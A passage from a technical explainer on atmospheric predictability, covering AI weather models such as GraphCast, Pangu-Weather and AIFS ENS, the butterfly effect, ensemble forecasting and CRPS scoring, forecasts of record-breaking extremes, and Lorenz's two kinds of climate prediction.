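For 732 start times in 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data, the adjusted states reduced the mean squared error at day ten by an average of 86%, which means the typical error fell by about 63%. The reduction in mean squared error ranged from 77% to 91% across all start times. In 61 cases that Vonich and Hakim optimised over 32 days, the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and was significantly higher than that of the unadjusted forecasts for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the typical uncertainty in estimates of the current weather.

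Choosing the starting state required knowing the following weeks of weather, so this is not a 30-day forecast. The tent map illustrates the difference between finding a starting state in hindsight and forecasting from one. Someone who already knows whether each of the next 20 values will fall in the lower or upper half of the range can work backwards to a starting value, accurate to about one part in a million, that produces exactly this sequence. Every possible sequence has such a starting value. A forecaster with a less accurate measurement cannot tell which of the many values compatible with it is the right one until the outcome is known.

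Still, the result is more than an arbitrary fit, because the two adjustable input states contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they have to reproduce. GraphCast can evidently follow the real large-scale weather closely for about a month from some starting state within normal measurement error. Vonich and Hakim took this as evidence that fast error growth at small scales might affect the large scales only weakly, and that the atmosphere's intrinsic predictability limit might therefore be longer than two weeks.

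Another explanation is that the adjusted states compensate for GraphCast's faults. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model. Its error fell most at day four, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same lead time. The comparison is somewhat biased against the adjusted states, because Pangu-Weather takes only one of the two input times and omits some of the adjusted variables. Even so, a large part of GraphCast's gain probably came from compensating for its faults rather than from a better estimate of the atmosphere.

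*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, November 2026) compared adjusting the starting state with adjusting the model itself for 36 dates in 2017. The model correction contained about 0.5% as many numbers as GraphCast. Over ten days, adjusting the state reduced the error by 79%, adjusting the model by 76% and adjusting both by 80%. A close match to past weather therefore doesn't show whether the original error lay in the starting state or in the model.

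They then used Pangu-Weather as a check during the search, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. Without this check, a change could correct only GraphCast's forecasts. The table gives the average reductions in the error of the 500-hectopascal height, the standard measure of large-scale weather.

| Starting state adjusted | GraphCast, state alone | Pangu-Weather, state alone |
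|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 79% | 14% |
| With the check | 31% | 21% |

The gap between the models shrank from 64 to 10 percentage points. GraphCast lost little accuracy when it also received its model correction, with a total reduction of 75%. A correction to GraphCast could therefore replace much of what had looked like a better starting state. The remaining 31% may include errors common to both models or to ERA5.

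In another test, correcting the model separately for each day reduced the ten-day error by 87%, but a model with this much freedom can more easily fit the details of one particular sequence. Vonich and Hakim wrote that this made them less certain of their earlier interpretation. They could not say how much of the match was physically meaningful and how much was overfitting. Until someone can tell the two apart, the 30-day result is weak evidence against a limit of about two weeks.

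### AI models without a butterfly effect

Vonich and Hakim's argument also depends on whether AI models represent error growth correctly. Selz and Craig tested six models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using starting conditions that differed by 0.1% of the normal uncertainty. All runs began on 26 June 2021, when strong thunderstorms were occurring over North America. For comparison, they ran ICON at grid spacings from 80 down to 2.5 kilometres.

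In the highest-resolution version of ICON, the variance of the wind grew by a factor of about 100,000 in 12 hours. The growth began in areas of rain and cloud and then spread to larger scales, as Selz and Craig had expected from twin experiments with other physics-based models. None of the AI models reproduced this sequence.

In the Pangu-Weather and Aurora models, small differences grew at the same rate as large ones, with no fast initial growth, so each reduction in the starting error added the same amount of lead time, without limit. The other four models had faster initial growth, but it came from numerical noise spread over the globe, not from storms. AI models usually run on graphics processors at reduced precision, and the resulting rounding errors can be larger than the tiny differences being tested. The fast growth disappeared completely in two of the four models when they ran on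 ordinary processors.

After about two days, differences grew in all the AI models at much the same rate as in ICON, so these results don't mean that the AI models lack chaos. Selz and Craig found no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, whose starting errors are a thousand times larger than those in the test. But a model without the effect cannot show how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable, and Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question.

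*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tests four AI models that use random inputs to produce a range of forecasts. It compares 50 forecasts from each model, all started on the same date in June 2021, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In all four models, the largest errors moved to larger scales over time, as expected. The evidence on fast error growth at small scales is weaker. At a wavelength of about 400 kilometres, errors in three of the models were already saturated at the start, so there was no growth left to observe. The fourth, NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth of the variance of ECMWF's ensemble, but its variance did not rise to saturation as expected.

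### Predicting large scales without the small ones

Selz and Craig suspected that the training data were responsible. Reconstructions such as ERA5 contain errors a thousand times larger than the differences in their test, so a model trained on them has no examples of how tiny errors grow. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame the data but propose a different cause, *coarse-graining*. This means describing a system by averages or large-scale variables and leaving out the fine detail. ERA5 represents the atmosphere on a grid of about 31 kilometres, and developers often train AI models to forecast in steps of 6 to 24 hours, so the training data don't show individual clouds forming and disappearing.

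To test this explanation, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a simplified system that Lorenz introduced in 1996, in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. They trained networks of identical design on the system's exact output, giving some networks only the slow variables at every tenth computing step and others all the variables at every step.

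The networks trained on the complete data reproduced the fast growth of small errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. In the networks trained on the coarsest data, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the real system. The training data had no measurement errors, so such errors cannot be the only reason AI models lack the butterfly effect.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with different time steps. They counted a forecast as useful for as long as its anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6. With 24-hour steps, the forecast was useful for 9.3 days and small errors grew slowly. With 1-hour steps, it was useful for only 2.0 days, and small errors grew fast at small scales before spreading to larger ones.

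The drop from 9.3 to 2.0 days has at least one other possible cause. A ten-day forecast takes 240 steps with the 1-hour network and only 10 with the 24-hour network, so the 1-hour network's faults have many more chances to accumulate. The 1-hour network also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and its fastest error growth did not always occur where it was raining. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore call the growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect. The experiment with Lorenz's system is stronger evidence for their explanation, because they could compare each network's error growth with that of the true system.

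Hassanzadeh and colleagues' most unusual evidence comes from an AI model that runs the weather backwards. They trained it on ERA5 to calculate yesterday's weather from today's, and it remained useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for a similar model running forwards. A physics-based model soon fails when run backwards, because friction smooths out small differences and reversing time makes them grow explosively. Coarse-graining also explains why the AI model lasts longer. It removes most of the small-scale motion in which friction acts, so the system the AI model learns is smoother and more nearly reversible than the atmosphere.

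Large-scale forecasts can succeed without simulating the small scales, as long as their average effect depends mainly on the large-scale state. A network does not need to place each thunderstorm correctly if it has learned how much heat and moisture thunderstorms usually carry upward under given conditions. If the model leaves out individual storms, errors in their positions also cannot grow and spoil the rest of the forecast.

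The same reasoning helps to explain why AI weather models work after learning from about 40 years of data. Lorenz and others had doubted that past records alone could provide good forecasts, and one estimate was that finding a past state sufficiently like today's would take 10³⁰ years. Coarse-graining makes the task easier because the large-scale state is simpler and its errors grow more slowly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also credit the networks' ability to learn from similar events in other parts of the world.

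However, thunderstorms still affect the real weather when a model leaves them out. The slow growth of differences between two AI forecasts shows how predictable the model is, but its skill depends on how long it stays close to the real weather. Making the starting difference between two runs of Pangu-Weather's 24-hour version small enough can keep them close together for any length of time, but its forecasts of real weather stop being useful after 9.3 days.

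Coarse-graining may also remove information that matters for other purposes. AI models have difficulty with extremes beyond anything in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing small scales are part of the reason. They expect the loss to matter most for long-term climate simulations, which have to represent conditions unlike those of the past.

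## How ensemble forecasts turn uncertainty into probabilities

Every weather forecast starts from an imperfect estimate of the current weather. If forecasters know roughly how large the errors in that estimate are, they can describe today's weather as a probability distribution over possible states and work out how the distribution will change. The later distribution would give the odds of rain, frost or a storm on any later day. The distribution starts narrow and usually spreads out as errors grow. Once it matches climatology, the forecast has no skill.

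### An equation for probabilities

For a deterministic system, an exact equation describes this change. Suppose that X is the list of numbers that make up the state, that dX/dt = F(X) is the rule by which it changes, and that ρ is the probability density of each state. The *Liouville equation* is

∂ρ/∂t + Σₖ ∂(ρFₖ)/∂Xₖ = 0.

The equation for the conservation of mass in a fluid has the same form. Ehrendorfer, in *The Liouville Equation in Atmospheric Predictability*, explains why by imagining many copies of the system, each started from a different possible state. The copies move, but none appear or disappear, so the density at any point changes only because copies enter or leave the region around it.

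In one of Ehrendorfer's examples, a single variable follows dx/dt = x − x³. Any positive value moves towards 1 and any negative value towards −1. Suppose a measurement gives 0.05, with a typical error of 0.1. A single forecast from 0.05 ends near 1. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value has a 31% chance of being negative, so the correct forecast is a 69% chance of ending near 1 and a 31% chance of ending near −1. The average of the two outcomes is 0.38, but the system is unlikely to end near that value.

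Nobody can solve the equation for a full weather model. Palmer (1999), in *Predicting uncertainty in forecasts of weather and climate*, gives several reasons. The models of the time already had about ten million variables, and the exact solution requires calculating the stretching in every one of those directions. It also requires tracing later states back to their starting points, which is numerically unreliable even over a day. "Rain in London in two days" covers an enormous number of possible states, and each would need its own calculation. Even a perfect solution would still contain errors from the starting distribution, which forecasters know only roughly.

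The meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed an approximation in *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969). Instead of the whole distribution, he forecast its mean, its variance and similar summaries. The logistic map shows both the appeal and the difficulty. If the possible values of x have mean m and variance V, their mean one step later is

4m(1 − m) − 4V.

A single forecast from m leaves out the last term, so it gives the wrong mean whenever there is any uncertainty. But calculating the next variance requires the third and fourth powers of x, and every later step requires still higher powers. Epstein had to cut the sequence off with an assumption, much as Lorenz did in his 1969 model. The number of variables is another obstacle, because ten million variables form about 50 trillion pairs, each with a covariance to forecast.

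Weather services therefore sample a few dozen starting states, run the ordinary forecast model from each and count how many runs produce rain. For a single question like whether it will rain, accuracy depends on the number of runs, not on the number of variables in the model. If the true probability of rain is 30%, the share of rainy runs among 50 independent ones typically differs from it by about 6.5 percentage points. Hardly any forecast users need the whole distribution, which would take far more than 50 runs to map.

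### What averaging gains

In 1974, the physicist Cecil Leith showed that even a small ensemble improves the best single estimate, and that about eight members achieve most of the possible gain. The arithmetic is short. In a perfect ensemble, the M members and the real outcome are independent draws from one distribution, with variance σ². The expected squared difference between one member and the outcome is 2σ², because both vary. The mean of the members varies less, with a variance of σ²/M, so its expected squared error is

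σ² + σ²/M = (1 + 1/M)σ².

With eight members, the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is 1.125σ², which is 87.5% of the way from a single forecast's 2σ² to the minimum of σ². With 50 members it is 1.02σ². At long lead times, the ensemble mean turns into the climatological average and each member into a randomly chosen realistic state, which is why the typical error of a saturated forecast is √2 times that of climatology.

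Averaging reduces the error little in the first day or two. While errors are small, a forecast from the unperturbed best estimate stays near the centre of the distribution, so its squared error is already about σ². It becomes like any other draw from the distribution only when errors grow large.

The ensemble mean is also a poor picture of the weather. If each member puts a storm in a slightly different place, the mean shows a broad, weak area of low pressure and no storm. Forecasters use the mean to estimate the most likely temperature next Thursday, but they need the individual members to work out the risk of a gale.

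### From observations to fifty forecasts

An operational forecast begins with *data assimilation*, which combines new observations with a short forecast, usually six hours long, from the previous starting state. The short forecast carries forward information from earlier observations and fills gaps over oceans and deserts. Suppose that it gives 10°C for some place with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer there reads 13°C with a typical error of 1°C. Weighting each value by one over its squared error gives

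(10/4 + 13/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 12.4°C,

with a typical error of 0.9°C, smaller than either source had alone. A weather service does this for millions of variables at once. It also has to convert the model's variables into whatever each instrument measures, such as the infrared radiation that reaches a satellite.

The next step is to create slightly different starting states. If forecasters choose disturbances without regard to the day's weather, most disturbances fade or grow slowly, and the forecasts stay too close together. Forecasters have developed three ways of finding disturbances that grow.

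The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction used *bred vectors* in its early ensembles, which began in 1992. To make one, forecasters add a small random disturbance to the starting state and run the model with and without it for several hours. They shrink the difference between the two runs to the size of the original disturbance, add it to the next starting state and repeat. After a few days, the difference consists mostly of the kinds of error that have recently been growing.

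ECMWF, which also started its ensemble in 1992, chose *singular vectors*, the disturbances that will grow most over a set period ahead. If M is the matrix that carries a small disturbance δ forward in time, and A describes the size and pattern of likely errors in the starting state, the leading singular vector is the δ that maximises

|Mδ|² / (δᵀA⁻¹δ).

The denominator is large for disturbances much bigger than the likely errors, so the calculation finds errors that are both plausible and harmful.

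The third method is an *ensemble of data assimilations*. The weather service repeats the assimilation several times, each time randomly altering the observations within their margins of error, and uses the differences between the results to estimate the uncertainty in the starting state. ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), combines this method with singular vectors (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*).

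Forecasts also go wrong because the model is imperfect, especially in how it represents processes smaller than its grid, such as individual clouds. Palmer describes an early remedy at ECMWF. The model multiplied the calculated effect of these processes by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, using the same number for neighbouring grid points and several time steps. Palmer shows four two-day forecasts of the western Pacific that started from identical states and differed only in these random numbers. Of two possible tropical cyclones, the western one became intense in the first forecast, the eastern one in the second, both in the third and neither in the fourth.

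In November 2024, ECMWF replaced the later version of this scheme with one that varies uncertain quantities inside the model's formulas for small-scale processes. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the upgrade, which included other changes, brought the largest improvement in upper-air ensemble scores since 2011.

The ensemble consists of 50 perturbed forecasts and one unperturbed forecast. They run four times a day on a grid of about 9 kilometres and extend to 15 days (Kocsis and Baran, 2026, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*). If 15 of the 50 perturbed forecasts show rain in a given place, the raw forecast is a 30% chance of rain. Many weather services then correct this forecast statistically, using errors in past forecasts.

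### Checking probabilities

A single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. A 30% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one, so testing it takes many forecasts. If a reliable system gives a 30% chance of rain on 1,000 independent days, it should rain on about 300 of them, give or take 14 or 15. If it rains on 400, the forecasts are almost certainly wrong. Successive days tend to have similar weather, so real tests need more than 1,000 days for the same confidence.

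A *reliability diagram* extends this test to all probabilities. It groups forecasts by their stated probability and plots that probability against how often the event occurred. For a reliable system, the points lie on the diagonal, so events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly reliable but has no skill. Good forecasts therefore also need *sharpness*, meaning the forecast distribution is as narrow as reliability allows.

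For quantities such as temperature, a quick test is to compare the ensemble's spread with the typical error of its mean. In a perfect ensemble of 50 members, the two should be about equal. If the error is larger, the spread is too small. A *rank histogram* gives more detail and is based on how many members lie below each observed value. With 50 members there are 51 possible positions, all equally likely in a reliable ensemble, so about 4% of observations should fall outside the ensemble's range. Too little spread makes the histogram U-shaped, because too many observations fall at or beyond the ends of that range.

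Comparing two systems requires a single score, and the usual choice is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). For members x₁ to x_M and outcome y, it is

CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between members. Lower scores are better. For example, if an ensemble has members 2, 4 and 9 and the outcome is 5, the distances to the outcome are 3, 1 and 4, which average 8/3. The distances between members are 2, 7 and 5, which sum to 14. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the second term is 28/18, or 14/9. The score is 8/3 − 14/9 = 10/9, or about 1.11.

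Comparing two step-shaped curves gives the same number. One curve gives the forecast probability that the value is at or below each level, and the other jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. The CRPS is the area under the squared difference between them. Between 2 and 4, the forecast probability is 1/3 and the other curve is at 0, so this interval contributes 2 × 1/9. The interval from 4 to 5 contributes 4/9, and the interval from 5 to 9 contributes 4 × 1/9. The total is again 10/9.

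In this example the ensemble mean is exactly 5, but the score isn't zero because two of the three members were far from the observed value. For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error, so meteorologists can compare an ensemble directly with a single forecast.

Subtracting the second term prevents forecasters from improving their scores by hiding their uncertainty. Suppose the outcome will be 0 or 10 with equal probability. A single forecast of 0, 5 or 10 has an average error of 5. An ensemble with one member at 0 and one at 10 has a first term of 5 and a second term of 2.5, so it scores 2.5 whichever outcome occurs. The CRPS is a *proper* score, which means that no forecast distribution has a better expected score than the true one.

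### Skill beyond two weeks

With a score for whole distributions, meteorologists can measure how long a forecast remains better than climatology in any respect. Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe (2015), in *Living with the butterfly effect*, call this lead time the *forecast skill horizon*. They report a study by Buizza and Leutbecher of ECMWF's ensemble forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013. The horizon is reached when the ensemble's average CRPS is no longer significantly lower than that of an ensemble made of past weather. The table gives the horizon in days for temperature at a height of about 1.5 kilometres. The first three columns include details down to about 170 kilometres, and the last includes only patterns larger than about 3,000 kilometres.

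| Region | Momentary value | Two-day average | Eight-day average | Momentary value, largest patterns only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North of 30°N | 23 | 25 | over 28 | over 32 |
| Tropics | 22 | 26 | over 28 | 26.5 |
| South of 30°S | 16.5 | 18 | 25 | 23 |

"Over 28" means that the ensemble still had skill at the longest lead time that Buizza and Leutbecher could check.

The skill horizon of 23 days is longer than the limit of about two weeks that twin experiments support because the two are defined differently. Twin experiments measure how long forecasts stay well correlated, or how long they take to become practically unrelated. The skill horizon lasts until a forecast has no advantage left over climatology, so it includes days when the forecast shifts the odds of a warm day by only a percentage point or two. Buizza and colleagues acknowledge that few users can benefit from so little skill.

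Averaging lengthens the forecast horizon because it reduces the unpredictable part of the weather. Suppose that daily temperature anomalies consist of a slow part with variance 1, which lasts for weeks, and a fast part with variance 9, which is independent from day to day. Knowing the slow part exactly explains only 10% of the variance of a single day. It explains 47% of the variance of an eight-day average, because averaging cuts the fast part's variance to 9/8. Averaging helps less with real weather, because cold days tend to follow cold days. Averaging over large areas has a similar effect.

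According to Buizza and colleagues, the physical sources of the slow part include unusual sea-surface temperatures, wet or dry soil, sea ice and the *Madden–Julian Oscillation*, a huge area of tropical rain clouds that travels eastwards around the equator. In 2013, ECMWF's ensemble could forecast this oscillation about 27 days ahead, but it could forecast the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that affects European winters, only about 13 days ahead. A forecaster can therefore estimate in early May whether the last week of the month is more likely than usual to be warm, but can forecast the temperature on a particular afternoon only a few days ahead.

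### Ensembles from neural networks

The first AI weather models made poor ensembles. Developers trained many of them to minimise squared error, which is lowest when the forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. If the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the network learns to forecast 5. These models' forecasts become smoother with lead time, and forecasts from different starting states stay too close together.

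Developers have found two ways around this. One is to use a *diffusion model*, such as GenCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024. GenCast starts each step with random noise and gradually refines it into a realistic state of the atmosphere, so different noise produces a different forecast. The other is to train a network directly on the CRPS, which rewards the right amount of spread. ECMWF did this for AIFS ENS, the ensemble version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System.

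During training, AIFS ENS makes two forecasts from the same starting state with different random inputs. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's 229 million parameters to lower the pair's CRPS against what actually happened. With only two members, the ordinary CRPS would train the network to produce too little spread, because the second term of the formula includes the zero distance between each member and itself. The *fair* CRPS corrects this by dividing by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M². In the example with members 2, 4 and 9, the second term rises from 14/9 to 7/3, and the score falls to 1/3.

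The fair version also has a flaw, because if one of two members is exactly right, the other can take any value without changing the score. Lang and colleagues therefore trained the network on a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS.

Training on the CRPS also means forecasts need less computation, because each step takes only one run of the network, whereas a diffusion model needs many. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compares the two methods in a regional model. The version trained on the CRPS had more realistic spread, but the diffusion version kept storms sharper and more coherent.

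ECMWF made AIFS ENS operational on 1 July 2025, alongside the physics-based IFS ensemble. According to Kocsis and Baran, AIFS ENS uses about a thousandth as much energy. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson (2025) compared the two ensembles over a year and found improvements of up to 25%, mainly in the upper air. Haiden and Chevallier report typical improvements of 5–15% for forecasts several days ahead. AIFS ENS did worse than the IFS ensemble on some quantities.

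| Quantity | AIFS ENS compared with the IFS ensemble | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Most upper-air variables | better, by up to 25% | Lang and Magnusson |
| Temperature at 2 metres, at weather stations | better at all lead times | Lang and Magnusson |
| Rain and snow | better by about 10%, or half a day to a day of lead time | Haiden and Chevallier |
| Tropical cyclones | better positions, but storms too weak | Haiden and Chevallier |
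| Temperature at a height of about 16 kilometres | worse | Lang and Magnusson |
| Wind at 10 metres, at weather stations | worse by about 4% | Kocsis and Baran |

Some of the losses probably come from the coarser grid of AIFS ENS, which has a spacing of about 30 kilometres compared with 9 for the other ensemble. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 millimetres of precipitation in 24 hours on the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early warning of a possible extreme event but forecast too little rain, and the shortfall was larger in AIFS ENS.

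The wind result, which comes from more than 9,000 weather stations in the autumn of 2025, depended heavily on local correction. Before correction, both ensembles scored worse than a simple climatology of each station's recent winds. One likely reason is that even a grid cell 9 kilometres wide cannot represent a sheltered valley or an exposed hilltop. After statistical correction, both beat climatology up to day 11, and the difference between them was mostly not significant after the first few days.

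These results all concern the first version of AIFS ENS. Version 2, which ECMWF introduced on 12 May 2026, replaced the CRPS mixture with a loss that compares forecasts and outcomes at several spatial scales, and added ocean waves and snow cover. AI forecasts like these still depend on a physics-based system to prepare their starting state. The first version performed worse when it started from the upgraded IFS's estimates of current weather, which is partly why ECMWF introduced version 2 and the IFS upgrade on the same day.

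*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared the IFS ensemble with an operational version of GenCast and with WeatherNext 2, a newer Google DeepMind model trained on the CRPS, using forecasts of land temperatures in 2022. Three days ahead, GenCast's CRPS was 17% lower than that of the IFS ensemble, and WeatherNext 2's was 25% lower. But a simple statistical correction lowered the IFS ensemble's own CRPS by 14%, which reduced GenCast's advantage to about 3% and WeatherNext 2's to about 13%. Much of GenCast's lead in this test therefore came from avoiding errors that weather services already know how to correct.

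### Wrong spread and shared errors

The most common fault of an ensemble is too little spread, especially near the ground. In Wessel and colleagues' test, the spread of the IFS ensemble was 65–70% of its typical error at short lead times and about 88% after five days. The spread matches the error much more closely higher up. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that the IFS ensemble's spread was within a few percent of its error from day 3 onward for every main variable except temperature at 2 metres.

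AIFS ENS has the opposite problem in parts of the upper air, where its spread is too large. Lang and Magnusson suspect this is because the first version started from the same disturbances as the IFS ensemble, even though AIFS ENS has smaller errors. AI models can therefore produce plenty of spread even though very small errors don't grow quickly in them.

An ensemble can have the right total spread but too much of it in some places and too little in others. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) tests for this by splitting the differences between members into separate patterns and comparing the spread in each pattern with the error in it. Over 100 forecasts, spread and error generally matched well for both ECMWF ensembles, with some mismatches early in the forecast.

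Errors that all members share are harder to deal with. If the model is too cold by an amount b in some situation, every member is too cold, and the expected squared error of the ensemble mean becomes

b² + (1 + 1/M)σ².

Adding members reduces only the second term. If b equals σ, going from 50 members to infinitely many reduces the squared error by 1%. The members also agree with one another as closely as before, so the ensemble gives no sign that anything is wrong. On 19 July 2022, London broke its temperature record with a temperature higher than any IFS member had forecast either 36 or 12 hours ahead.

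Statistical correction removes recurring errors, but not those that appear only in rare conditions. Palmer describes another defence, combining models from different research groups in the hope that their faults differ. This may work less well for AI models because many were trained on the same ERA5 data.

### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather tests all of these weaknesses together, because it is rare, matters most for warnings and lies outside the AI models' training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind the twin experiments) collects all cases in 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for their place and calendar month. The set contains 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each grid cell and time counts separately, so many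 of these records belong to the same weather event.

Zhang and colleagues tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, against ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Most of the AI models were more accurate across all weather, but the physics-based forecast had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. They also tended to fail on the same events, perhaps because they shared training data.

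Wessel and colleagues reply that the comparison was unfair because each AI model produces a single forecast from the middle of the range of possible outcomes. GraphCast's developers trained it on squared error, so it forecasts the average. The developers of Pangu-Weather and Fuxi used absolute error, for which the best forecast is the median. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the temperature will break a record by 3 degrees, and otherwise it will fall 3 degrees short. The average is 1 degree below the record and the median is 3 degrees below it. Even a perfect forecast of the average or the median would therefore predict too few records.

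This explains the missing records better than it explains the larger errors. On average, a randomly chosen member of a perfect ensemble falls short of record temperatures by as much as the ensemble mean does, but its typical error is larger. If smoothing were the only difference, the single physics-based forecast should have had a larger typical error than GraphCast, but its error was smaller. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues judged the physics-based forecast against starting states prepared with the same physics-based system, which may have favoured it.

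Comparing ensembles with each other avoids the problem of averages. The table shows Wessel and colleagues' results for heat records on land in 2022. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't.

| | IFS ensemble | IFS, corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over the IFS, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
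| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Observed records for each one expected from the forecasts | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

The last row tests reliability. Records occurred 48% more often than the IFS probabilities implied. The statistical correction made the probabilities too high, although it missed few records. Both AI ensembles had values close to 1. Even a perfect ensemble would miss more than the usual 2% in the second row, because that row includes only cases that turned out to be extreme.

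The ranking depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When checked against ERA5, the two AI ensembles lost most of their advantage and did worse than the IFS on some measures. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent test, and the AI ensembles again did better than the IFS on it. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10–19%, and GenCast by 7–16%. But half of the station records were still hotter than any member of the AI ensembles predicted, compared with 62–63% for the IFS.

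For heat, the evidence now favours the AI ensembles over the physics-based ensemble of 2022, which ECMWF has since improved. This evidence covers only one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that AI models extrapolate poorly. It is still unclear which kind of ensemble is better for extremes of rain and wind or for tropical cyclones, and the weak cyclones in AIFS ENS are a reason for caution. Physics World reports that Zhang's group is now running its own tests on AI ensembles.

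## Lorenz's two kinds of climate prediction and the forecasting of seasons

Ensemble forecasts lose nearly all their skill for individual days within about three weeks, yet forecasters publish outlooks for whole seasons. Much of the reasoning behind these outlooks appears in Lorenz's 1975 paper *Climatic Predictability*, which divides climate prediction into two kinds.

Lorenz defined weather as the complete state of the atmosphere at one instant and climate as the statistics of many such states. Statistics taken over all time would never change, leaving nothing to predict, so he defined climate over a long but finite span. He thought the right length depended on the purpose, with millennia suited to studying ice ages and decades to farming. He hesitated to call fluctuations within a year or two "climatic", but noted that the same methods apply to them and require far less computation.

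*Prediction of the first kind* means forecasting how these statistics will change as the span moves forward in time, for example whether next winter will be colder than normal. *Prediction of the second kind* means estimating how the statistics would differ under different conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air, regardless of the order in which events occur. A calculation for doubled carbon dioxide becomes a prediction of the first kind only if someone also predicts that the concentration will double. Lorenz thought that people worried about the next century would want the first kind, since the climate would change somewhat anyway, but might have to settle for the second.

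Both of Lorenz's kinds of prediction concern climate. Later writers often use "first kind" for *initial-value problems*, where the answer depends on the starting state, and "second kind" for *boundary-value problems*, where it depends on outside conditions. In that usage, tomorrow's weather forecast is also a prediction of the first kind. Seasonal forecasts fit neither label well, because sea temperature is an outside condition for the atmosphere alone but part of the starting state for the atmosphere and ocean together.

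### How slowly large errors saturate

The limit on weather forecasts depends on how fast small errors grow. Lorenz argued that prediction of the first kind depends instead on how slowly large errors approach saturation. In the earlier example, daily temperatures have a slow part with variance 1 and weather noise with variance 9, so the error saturates at 20, the mean squared difference between two unrelated days. Within a few weeks, the noise in a forecast is unrelated to the real noise, and the mean squared error reaches 18. The last 2 units appear only as the forecast of the slow part also becomes unrelated to the real one, which may take months if the slow part follows the temperature of the sea.

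Lorenz warned that a model can reproduce the growth of small errors well and still represent this last stage poorly. Small errors grow mainly because winds move air with different properties from place to place, while a different process may keep large errors below saturation. His main candidate was sea-surface temperature, which influences the weather but changes more slowly. He also mentioned solar activity and ice sheets. A forecast that the next century will not bring an ice age is almost certain to be right. An almost-intransitive system, which keeps one set of statistics for a long time without any obviously slow component, could be predictable in the same way.

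Climate of this sort must also become unpredictable eventually, because averaging cannot make a non-periodic series periodic. But how far ahead it can be predicted may depend on the averaging period. In Lorenz's example, annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages might be predictable twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

Lorenz argues that if one pattern of sea-surface temperature tends to bring different weather from another, a seasonal forecaster can replace climatology with the average for the current pattern. This gives some skill for as long as the sea-surface pattern is predictable, and for moderate lead times it may be enough to assume that the pattern will persist. The method combines prediction of the first kind, to forecast the sea surface, with prediction of the second kind, to work out what weather goes with a given sea surface.

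In 1975 the obstacle was a lack of data. Suppose that the average winter temperatures under two sea-surface patterns differ by half of the year-to-year standard deviation. For that difference to reach two standard errors, a forecaster needs about 32 winters of each pattern. If each pattern occurs in one winter out of five, that takes about 160 years of records.

### Does predictability of one kind hinder the other?

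Lorenz concluded that the more predictable a climate is in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second, which he called a "perhaps unexpected general conclusion". If the coming decade is predictable, it must differ from the long-run climate in some known way. A simulation of that decade is therefore a poor sample of the long-run statistics, and estimating the effect of carbon dioxide requires simulating a much longer period.

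A simple model can test this. Let the average temperature anomaly x of each year depend on the year before:

xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + εₜ,

where ε is random noise and φ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive years. Knowing this year's value explains a share φ² of next year's variance. To measure the effect of a changed condition, a modeller compares the average of n simulated years with and without it. If σ is the standard deviation of single years, the standard error of the difference is approximately

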